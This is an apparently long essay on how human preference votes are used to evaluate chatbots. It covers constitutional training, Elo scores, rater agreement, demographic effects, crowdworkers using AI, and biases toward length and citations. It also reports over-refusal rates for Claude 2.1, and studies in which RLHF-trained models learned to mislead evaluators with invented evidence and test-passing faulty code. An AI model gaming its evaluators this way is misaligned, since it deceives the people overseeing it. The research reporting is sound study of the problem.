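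The training may also have kept the models more alike than their constitutions were. The researchers used the same database of prompts for both models, and Anthropic later called this a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have had little relevance to those prompts. For example, a principle about accommodating disabilities would have little effect on a model if hardly any of the training prompts involved disability.

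The developers also had to choose how to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. Their first models were so cautious that a user who typed "hey" might get an apology for earlier harmful responses. The team traced this to the large share of harmlessness data used to train the preference model, and reduced the weight of that data after looking at human evaluations. The evaluations showed that the old balance was wrong, but the researchers still had to choose the new one. Both final models used the same weight, so the study compares the constitutions at only one balance. At another weight, the gap between them might be larger or reversed.

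Training draws principles from the constitution at random, so an idea that appears in several principles has more influence than one that appears once. The word "harmless" appears six times in the Standard constitution. Huang and colleagues merged duplicates in the Public constitution so that no idea would get extra weight by accident. If the Standard model really is a little more harmless, this difference could be part of the reason.

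### Later human tests

Anthropic has continued to use human comparisons for its commercial models. Its *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) describes much the same turn-by-turn test, with separate instructions for each task, but reports win rates against a baseline instead of Elo scores. The company also warns that the votes are noisy and that crowdworkers' conversations don't fully represent ordinary use.

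These tests compare finished products that differ in size, data and much else besides the constitution. They can support a claim about a baseline, but they can't show that constitutional training caused an improvement. They also include some real examples of the two-criterion problem.

Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* uses Claude 3 Opus as the baseline, which sets Opus's win rate at 50 per cent. The company gives no margins of error.

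| Model | Coding | Creative writing | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 62% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Opus (baseline) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude 2.1 | 33% | 34% | 55% |
| A helpful-only model | Not given | Not given | 17% |

Claude 2.1, the oldest of the three commercial models, had the highest harmlessness score. That puts it on the frontier, but hardly anyone would choose it over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it scored only 3 points higher on harmlessness and 27 points lower on coding. It was also known for refusing too much. In a separate test of about 200 innocent requests, it refused 35 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic describes the winner on harmlessness in these tests as the less harmful response and doesn't mention evasiveness, so Claude 2.1's caution may have helped it.

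The helpful-only model scored 17 per cent, a deficit of about 275 Elo points. This is reassuring about the test, because it shows that raters easily recognised a chatbot without safety training. We can learn much less from their votes about the commercial models, which all scored between 47 and 55 per cent.

Some of those small differences didn't last. In this test Claude 3 Opus finished ahead of the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet on harmlessness, by 50 per cent to 47. Anthropic's later *Model Card Addendum* of October 2024 used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the baseline, and Claude 3 Sonnet finished ahead of Opus by 49 per cent to 47. Either the raters and their prompts had changed or the original difference was mostly noise.

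The October test also compared an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet directly with the version it replaced. The upgrade won 61 per cent of votes for work with documents, 58 per cent for creative writing and 52 per cent for coding, but 48 per cent for harmlessness. On those figures, neither version beats the other on both helpfulness and harmlessness, though a 48 per cent win rate is so close to even that it would take thousands of votes to establish that the decline was real. Automated tests showed a similar trade-off. In a collection of real conversations, the upgrade wrongly refused 5 per cent of harmless messages, down from 11 per cent, but correctly refused 89 per cent of toxic ones, down from 96 per cent. Anthropic's specialists, however, found its overall rate of harm slightly better than before.

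A search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 turned up no study in which people chose between versions trained on different constitutions, or between a constitution-trained version and a rival. The search didn't cover Anthropic's reports on its newest models. In the recent papers that it did find, people mostly check the automated measurements:

- *Reflect* (2026) uses an AI judge to score how well answers conform to a constitution, which its authors distinguish from general human preference. Fifty people rated answers so that the researchers could check the judge.
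- *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tests models against the 75 principles that Huang and colleagues collected from the public. GPT-5.2 ranks the answers, and the researchers convert its rankings into 30,000 pairwise preferences.
- *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a test with correct answers that are supposed to follow from a constitution. Human reviewers answered 20 questions each, with the constitution to hand and the official answers hidden, to check that they do.

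## How far raters agree, and what disagreement means

A version that wins 55 per cent of the votes may be only slightly better than its rival, or it may be much better but raters often miss the difference. To tell which, researchers need to know how often people who see the same two answers make the same choice.

The votes in the constitutional test can't show how far raters agree, because no two raters had the same conversation. To measure agreement, researchers have to collect a second vote on pairs that someone has already judged.

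If that vote comes from another member of the crowd, it measures agreement between raters, which shows how much a result depends on who cast the vote. If it comes from a specialist, or from the researchers who wrote the instructions, it measures agreement with experts. The original rater can also judge the pair again a few days later, without seeing their first choice, which measures test-retest agreement. Differences in taste between people can't explain low test-retest agreement, because only one person is involved.

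High agreement doesn't prove that the judgements are good, since raters who share a bias will make the same mistakes.

### Correcting for chance

Two people who choose between answers without reading them will agree about half the time. Agreement of 50 per cent is therefore worth nothing, and 70 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. Kappa, the statistic mentioned earlier for ratings of harm, corrects for this:

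κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs, each chooses answer A 50 times, and they agree on 70 pairs. By chance alone, they would be expected to agree on 50. They agreed on 20 more pairs than that, out of a possible 50 more, so κ is 20/50, or 0.4.

Chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose the raters label 100 single answers as harmful or harmless, and each calls 10 of them harmful. If they picked those 10 at random, they would both say "harmless" about 81 times and both say "harmful" about once, agreeing on 82 answers. If they actually agree on 86, κ is 4/18, or 0.22. That is lower than their κ for the pairs, even though they agreed on only 70 per cent of the pairs.

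### Who the raters were

For the April 2022 study, Bai and colleagues began with US workers on Mechanical Turk who had the site's "master" qualification. They had also tried its general and international workers, but spot-checks suggested that their work was of considerably lower quality. They then reviewed the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80 per cent of the data so far, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They also hired people through Upwork, where paying by the hour made it easier to encourage careful work. The Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and ended up supplying about 80 per cent of all the data.

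The researchers chose raters for their writing rather than the quality of their votes, because writing was easier to check. They guessed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations would also judge answers well. The guess is reasonable, and good writing also helps because raters have to supply half of each conversation, but someone who writes well can still vote carelessly.

When the researchers later compared the crowdworkers' choices with their own on about 320 pairs, the two agreed about 63 per cent of the time, which the researchers called poor compared with similar projects. If A and B were chosen equally often, κ would be about 0.26. Neither figure shows how often two crowdworkers would have agreed with each other.

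The figure is also rough. With 320 pairs, sampling error alone gives a range of about 58 to 68 per cent, and the researchers suspected that these pairs were unrepresentative, because their preference model also did several points worse on them than on the full test set. In most of the data the pairs came from, one model had written both answers, which probably made them harder to tell apart than answers from two different versions. But the researchers had already removed the votes with the weakest preferences, which should have made agreement easier.

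The December 2022 votes came from Surge AI's workers, so the 63 per cent figure may not apply to them. Nobody can now repeat the earlier tests with the original pool of workers, because Amazon set 30 September 2026 as the date for Mechanical Turk's permanent closure. The service once had more than 500,000 workers, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*.

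### What 63 per cent agreement costs

Suppose that one answer in each pair is truly better, that researchers and crowdworkers are equally good at spotting it, and that they make their mistakes independently. Two such raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If a is the chance that one rater is right, then

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.63

which makes a about 0.755. Each rater picks the better answer roughly three times out of four.

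Now take a version whose answers are truly better in 60 per cent of comparisons. It wins when its answer is better and the rater notices, and also when its answer is worse and the rater gets it wrong:

0.6 × 0.755 + 0.4 × 0.245 = 0.551

The version wins 55.1 per cent of the votes, and its lead shrinks from 70 Elo points to about 36. By the earlier formula for planning a test, a 60 per cent win rate takes about 190 votes to detect, while 55.1 per cent takes about 750, nearly four times as many. Under these assumptions, the number of votes needed grows by a factor of about 1/κ, which can be used to make a quick estimate for any other group of raters.

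The Elo score still accurately summarises what the crowd chose, but rater error matters when a developer wants to claim that the new answers are better, and not only that people picked them more often. In the December test, the smallest helpfulness gap that was clearly more than chance was about 32 points, by the rough estimate given earlier. If those raters were as accurate as this calculation assumes, a version had to give the better answer about 59 per cent of the time to produce that gap.

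The assumption of equal accuracy probably overstates how accurate the crowdworkers were. If the researchers were better judges, the crowdworkers must have been less than 75 per cent accurate for agreement to be only 63 per cent.

| Researchers pick the better answer | Crowdworkers pick the better answer | Votes won by a version that is better 60% of the time | Votes needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
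| 75.5% | 75.5% | 55.1% | 750 |
| 90% | 66% | 53.3% | 1,850 |
| 100% | 63% | 52.6% | 2,900 |

When votes are expensive, it is better to use them on new conversations than to have three people judge each pair, apart from a small set of repeats to measure agreement. If each person is right 75.5 per cent of the time, the majority of three is right 85 per cent of the time, and the test needs only about 400 pairs. But judging those pairs takes 1,200 votes, compared with 750 if every vote goes to a new pair.

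The calculation also wrongly assumes that raters are equally accurate on every pair. If they were always 75.5 per cent accurate, a version could never win more than 75.5 per cent of the votes, even if its answers were always better. But in a 2021 study by Askell and colleagues, raters with the same Mechanical Turk qualification chose a 13-billion-parameter model over a 200-million-parameter one 87 per cent of the time. Raters are evidently much more accurate when the difference is large. Neighbouring versions from one training run usually differ only a little, so rater mistakes could increase the number of votes needed to compare them by well over fourfold.

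### Where the scores stopped rising

In that 2021 test, scores rose by roughly 95 Elo points for each fourfold increase in model size, up to 13 billion parameters. If the trend had continued, raters would have chosen the 52-billion-parameter model over the 13-billion one about 63 per cent of the time, but they chose it only 55 per cent of the time. With the 6,000 votes spread over 14 pairs, chance would rarely shift a pair's win rate by more than 5 points, so the slowdown was probably real.

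Askell and colleagues didn't believe the two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the raters, who had received only simple instructions and had an incentive to finish quickly. This is plausible, but the requests could also have been too easy to show a difference. If someone asks for a thank-you note, both models may write a perfectly good one, and even a careful rater would have little reason to prefer either. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could give the same pairs to more skilled raters with no reason to hurry. If those raters preferred the larger model more often than the original raters did, the original raters had missed differences between the responses.

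By April 2022, Bai and colleagues had hired professional writers to compose high-quality answers and found that crowdworkers preferred the chatbot's answers about 57 per cent of the time. The researchers warned that this result might not reflect performance on real tasks.

Models have since become far stronger, which makes the problem more serious. Almost anyone can see that an answer is rude or ignores the question, but noticing that one of two polished summaries misstates the law takes legal training and some time. If a new version scores no higher than the old one, it may be no better, or it may be better in ways the raters can't see.

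People can still tell many recent models apart. In Petrova and colleagues' comparison of 28 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6 per cent probability of being the best by participants' overall votes, although many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. A developer who worries that raters can no longer tell versions apart can include an older version known to be worse at difficult tasks. If raters don't notice the difference on those tasks, a tie between the old and new versions is weak evidence about the quality of either.

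### Agreement among experts

Expert raters still disagree. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 16 raters with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports written by AI systems. Three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two agreed 71.4 per cent of the time. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, that gives κ = (0.714 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.43.

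All three experts chose the same report in 57.8 per cent of the pairs. If they had chosen at random, they would have agreed 25 per cent of the time. Three votes between two reports always produce a majority, so a dataset that records only the majority choice doesn't show whether the experts were unanimous or split.

Agreement was highest for reports on law and regulation, with a κ of 0.50, and lowest for the arts, at 0.35, perhaps because people can check a legal claim but have to rely more on taste when judging an essay on painting. The researchers had kept only the best two reports for each question, which made the experts' task harder, so the 71 per cent figure probably understates how well the experts could tell good reports from bad ones.

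The practical upper limit for any model trained to predict these preferences could be much higher than the 71.4 per cent given by Lv and colleagues, because that figure is how often one fallible expert agrees with another. Under the same simple assumptions as before, each expert is right about 83 per cent of the time and the majority of three about 92 per cent. A model that always recognised the better report would therefore match the majority label about 92 per cent of the time.

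### Agreement with one's own earlier choice

Raters don't always agree with their own earlier votes. In a study reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a 2026 paper on personalised chatbots, participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on personal details about the participant, and the other didn't. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again. They chose the same answer as before in 51 of those pairs, or 68 per cent.

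These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they were in the best position to know what they wanted, and the researchers had selected pairs of answers that differed substantially. Even so, almost a third of their choices changed within three days.

Participants could also call the answers "about the same", so some changes were from a preference to a tie, and chance agreement was below 50 per cent. About 18 per cent of judgements in the main study were ties. With the same share of ties, people answering at random on their return would have picked the original side about 41 per cent of the time. Correcting for chance gives an agreement of roughly 0.46.

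Choices that participants first called "much better" held up 74 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for "slightly better". The difference makes sense, but it could easily be due to chance, with only 75 comparisons from ten people.

If the 68 per cent figure held for chatbot tests in general, two people with the same tastes, each as changeable as these participants, would agree only about 68 per cent of the time. That is just five points above the 63 per cent agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, so deep differences between the two groups would explain little of their disagreement. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different tasks and voting scales. Bai and colleagues could have tested it by asking some of their crowdworkers to vote twice.

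### When there may be no right answer

The cost calculation assumed that one answer in each pair is better. That is fair for an arithmetic question, but one reader of a condolence letter may want warmth and another brevity, and neither is making a mistake. A third reader may have no preference until a researcher asks for one.

Suppose 100 people judge the same two letters, and 60 choose letter A. The table shows three situations that would all produce this result.

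| | Error | Different tastes | No settled view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why 60 choose A | A is better, but each rater has only a 60% chance of seeing it | 60 people reliably prefer A, and 40 reliably prefer B | Each person decides on the spot, with a 60% chance of A |
| Two raters agree | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| A rater repeats their own choice | 52% | 100% | 52% |
| Effect of changing the wording or the order | Small | Small | Possibly large |
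| What more votes reveal | Which letter is better | The average taste of this crowd | The average reaction to this set-up |

Agreement between raters is the same in every column, so it can't identify the cause of disagreement. Having the same raters vote again identifies stable differences in taste, but separating error from unsettled views takes a further experiment, such as changing the wording of the question. Disagreement in real votes surely comes from a mixture of these causes, and the mixture will vary with the subject.

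The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. If raters are making mistakes, collecting more votes helps a lot. If they have different tastes, more votes from the same crowd only measure its average preference more precisely, and it may be better to report results for each group or let users choose a style. If raters have no settled view, the developer may be optimising the chatbot for the way the test presented the question.

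### Preferences that form during the test

In their 2026 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that AI researchers have paid too little attention to unsettled views. They draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decision-making. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when an interviewer repeated a political question months later. Psychologists later showed that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

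Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four things a response can contain. In a non-attitude, the person has no preference and answers to be cooperative. A constructed preference is real at the time but depends on what the person happened to notice. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the test, such as confusing instructions. A genuine preference stays the same over time and under different wordings.

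Some raters in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100, gave similar answers very different scores. One person rated a friendly offer of help in reply to "Hello" three times, scoring it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. That answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the score probably depended on which impression came first.

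The researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Non-attitudes therefore made up 57 per cent of these inconsistent cases, not of all human feedback. The researchers also separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences largely by subject. They counted an unstable score for a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about, so the proportions depend heavily on how many greetings were in the sample.

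They also examined PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful requests were. Some pairs of requests had the same meaning in different words, and 16.7 per cent of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Less consistent raters also tended to rate requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests.

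Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases results towards permissiveness. Part of the effect may come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency will tend to keep strict raters. Those raters may be more careful, or may just be using one end of the scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and did well on clear-cut items, which suggests that inattention wasn't the cause. Age, politics, personality and similar traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid it by recruiting a particular kind of person.

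All of this evidence comes from numerical scores, and choosing between two answers is easier than scoring them. A person who can't decide whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 may still reliably prefer it to an insult. But when two versions give equally good greetings, the rater still has to choose one, and the vote is close to a coin toss. Constructed preferences may matter more in the constitutional tests, where raters had to weigh a small hint of danger against a useful explanation. The December instruction to favour explained refusals probably helped form some of the preferences the tests measured, because it gave raters a specific consideration to look for.

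Raters can also be consistent and still disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical. Each would pass a test-retest check. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers interpret the word for themselves in April 2022, so some of the disagreement could have been of this kind. Reducing it would take a clearer instruction rather than more raters.

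### Differences between groups

If raters' tastes differ, the result of a test depends on who votes. Suppose people under 35 choose the new version 60 per cent of the time, and people over 55 choose it 45 per cent of the time. Votes from the younger group alone would give it a lead of about 70 Elo points, while votes split evenly between the two groups would give it about 17. More votes from the younger group would make the 70-point figure more precise but no more representative.

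Petrova and colleagues recruited US and UK participants by age, ethnicity and politics to look for such differences. Age mattered most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons over 55. Older participants also called ties more often (12.5 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent for the youngest).

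Ranks can exaggerate small differences, because a few Elo points may move a model several places when scores are close. Each of the 22 groups also supplied only about 130 to 190 comparisons per model, so some of the movement must be due to chance, even though the researchers' statistical method combines information across groups to reduce chance variation. But chance affects the ethnic and political groups too, which makes the larger shift by age more convincing. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the mix of raters matters.

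*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports more similarity. Its 550 raters, mostly in the US and UK, chose the preferable action in short scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. People of different nationalities, ages and genders chose actions that showed a given trait about equally often. Similar averages are limited evidence of agreement, because two groups could each favour the assertive action half the time but in different situations. Choosing how to act in a scenario also differs from choosing between chatbot answers, where older and younger people may like different styles of writing.

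Neither study settles how much demographics affected the constitutional tests. The April 2022 crowd was small and mainly American, so its tastes could easily have been unusual, and a different group of 20 prolific workers might have given somewhat different scores.

### Raters who ask an AI

Human votes are supposed to provide a check that doesn't depend on an AI system's judgement, but they can't do that if raters pass the task to a chatbot. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers in their data. The share was 60 per cent among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers may be missing some. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

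The survey measures only the language model use that researchers noticed among crowdworkers, and actual use may be much higher. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which 34 per cent of participants on Prolific said they used language models to answer open-ended questions.

These figures concern written answers, and there is no comparable figure for choices between two chatbot replies. But raters in comparison tests can also use a chatbot. They can have it write their messages, which would probably make the conversations more alike and less like ordinary use, or they can paste in both replies and ask which is better. Researchers usually catch AI-written text by its style or by how quickly it arrives, but they can't use style to tell whether a chatbot made the choice between A and B.

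This kind of cheating could raise the agreement figures. Suppose a third of raters ask the same chatbot, and it gives them all the same choice on each comparison. In one pair of raters out of nine, both rely on the chatbot and so always agree. If the other pairs still agree 63 per cent of the time, overall agreement rises to 67 per cent, although fewer people are reading the answers.

*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a way to detect answers copied from a language model without knowing the right answers. It builds on peer prediction, which scores raters by how much their answers reveal about other raters' answers. The new method gives credit only for information that a language model couldn't have supplied. In tests on real datasets, it detected low-effort cheating effectively. It still has difficulty with honest raters who agree with the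 model on nearly everything, because their votes look much like copied ones. Such raters would be common in a test where most of the differences were obvious.

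## When the preferred answer is not the better one

Suppose two versions of a chatbot are equally accurate, but version B writes longer answers, and raters choose the longer answer 58 per cent of the time. After 1,000 votes, B leads by 56 Elo points, about five times the standard error. The test is reliable, because new raters with the same habit would produce much the same lead. But it isn't a valid test of accuracy, because the votes reflect length, and collecting more of them would only make the misleading score more precise.

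A developer who argues from "raters prefer B" to "B is better" therefore needs three further premises:

1. Raters can tell which answer is better.
2. They vote on the quality that the researchers asked about.
3. Their requests resemble those of real users.

If any of these fails, the votes are much weaker evidence that B is better.

### Whether raters can tell

In April 2022, Bai and colleagues told raters that lying isn't helpful, but the raters still often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. A made-up address is one of the easiest falsehoods to catch, since the rater only has to click on it. The raters evidently did little fact-checking, as the researchers had expected.

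The preference models trained on these votes could also be badly wrong about facts. In one test item, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the chatbot says it doesn't know and suggests Google. In the other, it claims to have searched, then explains fluently that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 of their votes. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.) The preference models strongly favoured the false explanation. The mistake is partly excusable, because the honest reply was useless and the researchers had written the false one by hand, so it differed from the answers the models had learned from.

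Chatbots that search the web now give real sources, but users don't always check what the sources say. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of such chatbots from visitors to the Chatbot Arena site. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, an AI system checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 in the voting model. If these are ordinary log-odds, an answer with one standard deviation more of either kind would win about 57 per cent of votes against an otherwise equal rival. This is a correlation, so something else about heavily cited answers may have attracted the votes.

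Researchers judging scientific answers behave differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from the voting site for scientific questions introduced in *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The 102 researchers who voted could open the cited papers. They preferred answers with a wider range of sources but fewer citations overall. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. Longer answers had no significant advantage. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, raters with PhD-level training also marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

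Expertise probably helps, but we can't conclude that it solves the problem, because the site also gave both models the same papers to work from and removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points. This left the voters with fewer superficial differences to react to.

### Training on approval

The problem could get worse if a developer uses people's approval both to train a chatbot and to test it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect by having people judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning.

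In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions, and they didn't know which version of the model had written the answer.

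Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, using rewards from either a preference model based on Chatbot Arena votes or a model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because their evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
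|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely improved. The last column uses only questions that both versions got wrong, so changes in how often the model was right don't distort it. In the middle row, evaluators were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time after training, which is worse than chance.

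The evaluators were still making an effort when they judged the trained models. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained version. But the trained reading model supported its wrong choices with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments, and the trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the evaluators' own tests. In one published example, the trained model's faulty program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's faulty program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

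In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in this experiment. During training, the code cut each passage so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The preference models that supplied the reward did not receive the passage at all. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

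They repaired the version based on Chatbot Arena votes by giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed near 50. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The programming task had milder faults, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

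The critique badly weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It weakens the findings about the evaluators less, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. Careful people who had the passage and a financial reason to get the answer right still approved around two thirds of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to argue well. Raters in a chatbot comparison usually have less information. They do see a second answer, which may expose a mistake unless both answers make it.

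Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in real products.

People have some ability to resist wrong answers, however. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed questions with an assistant that argued for a particular answer. When participants received no feedback, the assistant persuaded them 81 per cent of the time if its answer was true and 48 per cent if it was false. If true and false answers had been equally common, about 63 per cent of the answers they accepted would have been true. When the assistant gave written hints instead of a conversation, feedback reduced participants' reliance on unhelpful hints from 29 per cent to 4 per cent. Raters who compare chatbots seldom get feedback on which answer was correct.

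### Whether raters judge what researchers ask about

Even raters who could spot a mistake may base their vote on something else. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers scored answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, while another group marked specific errors in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and changes to information the user had supplied lowered it much less.

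The researchers then told the models to write either assertively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers tended to miss factual errors, especially in assertive answers. By the researchers' count, the cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more.

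Tone affected these crowdworkers' answers even though the researchers had asked them specifically about factual errors. An attention check in the same study had a similar result. When crowdworkers saw an answer that belonged to a different question, they rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it down for factual accuracy, which didn't depend on the question.

The models in that study are old, and its expert figures come from the researchers who proposed the idea. The study is still a good reason to doubt that a separate vote on honesty would solve the problem, because a rater who has already decided that an answer is good may also find it honest.

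Later evidence on raters' tastes is more mixed. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or flattery) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers took the majority choice. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong preference model was more likely to (+0.36).

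The results behind the average differ by feature. Preference models chose the answer with a list 89.5 per cent of the time and disagreed with people in only about 15 per cent of those pairs, so people must have liked the lists too. For jargon and vagueness, the preference models disagreed with people more than half the time. In ordinary training data, when only one of two answers had a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. Some of this preference may be good judgement, since a list is often the clearest way to set out steps.

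People chose the flattering answer about half the time, while AI judges chose it 75 to 85 per cent of the time. This result is reassuring about human raters, but the test was fairly easy. In a sample pair, the flattering answer congratulated the user on an "insightful question" about exercise, which many readers would find silly. The raters also hadn't written the messages, so the chatbot was flattering someone else. In the constitutional tests, raters wrote their own messages, and people may be less critical of praise for their own ideas.

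In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that an answer's length was more strongly associated with its score than any of the eleven other features they measured. They studied 29,347 answers from PRISM, a dataset of chatbot answers that people scored out of 100. Before scoring any answers, the 1,396 participants rated how much they cared about seven qualities. These did not include length, and helpfulness and factual accuracy came top, at nearly 90 out of 100 each.

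| One standard deviation more of | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 points |
| Relevance to the request | +3.7 points |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 points |
| Warnings and caveats | About zero |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.1 points |

These figures compare answers to the same message and adjust for which model wrote them. The length effect is real but moderate compared with the typical gap of 52 points between the highest and lowest scores in a conversation.

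Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, since the typical answer in PRISM had only 57 words and a person who wants information may reasonably prefer 90. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. Some surely were more informative, but length doesn't make an answer more accurate, and Chen and colleagues had no independent check on accuracy. So raters may sincerely vote for the answer that seems more factual while judging factuality partly by length. Asking them for their reasons wouldn't reveal this, because their stated reasons closely followed what they thought of an answer and had little to do with its measurable features.

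The effect of length also depends on the task. In *Search Arena*, the length coefficient was 0.334 overall, or roughly a 58 per cent win rate for an answer one standard deviation longer. The coefficient was less than half that for simple factual questions. A developer can check for this effect fairly easily by comparing the lengths of the winning and losing answers. If the new version wins mainly when it writes more, the developer should ask whether users want longer answers.

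### Whether the tasks resemble real use

Crowdworkers preferred the 2022 chatbot to professional writers 57 per cent of the time, a lead of roughly 50 Elo points. Bai and colleagues had hired the writers for their record of successful writing work.

Writers composed whole conversations between a user and an ideal assistant. The researchers removed the assistant's last reply, had their model write 17 replacements, and took the one that their preference model ranked in the middle. Crowdworkers then ranked it against the writer's reply. Taking the middle reply was fair because the best of 17 would have made the model look better than it usually is.

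The test's weak point was its requests, many of which the researchers called "softball questions". One asked to be told all about fracking. The model gave the kind of broad, competent summary it could produce easily, while the writer's shorter reply included an arguably misleading statistic. The researchers doubted that anyone would get much practical value from asking for help in these ways, and they expected the model to fall well short of what a skilled human assistant could do by chat.

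The researchers' own harder questions support that view, because they exposed a failure that a crowdworker asking about fracking would never see. When the researchers asked their chatbot whether five is greater than seven, it said yes. When they pointed out the contradiction, it gave a muddled reply that ended by calling five the smaller number.

The result also varied with the model. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful-only chatbot to the writers 51 per cent of the time, and the writers' results didn't fit well with the researchers' other Elo scores. Bai and colleagues suspected that the writers' requests differed from the crowdworkers' usual ones, so they showed the writers' score as a wide band. If different requests can shift the scores, a version's lead in one set of conversations may not carry over to another.

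The writers' comparison also included a reply about the origin of the word "gaol" in which the chatbot got some details slightly wrong. The researchers thought most readers would need reference material to notice. They concluded that human feedback no longer penalises a model's errors properly once they are subtle enough.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

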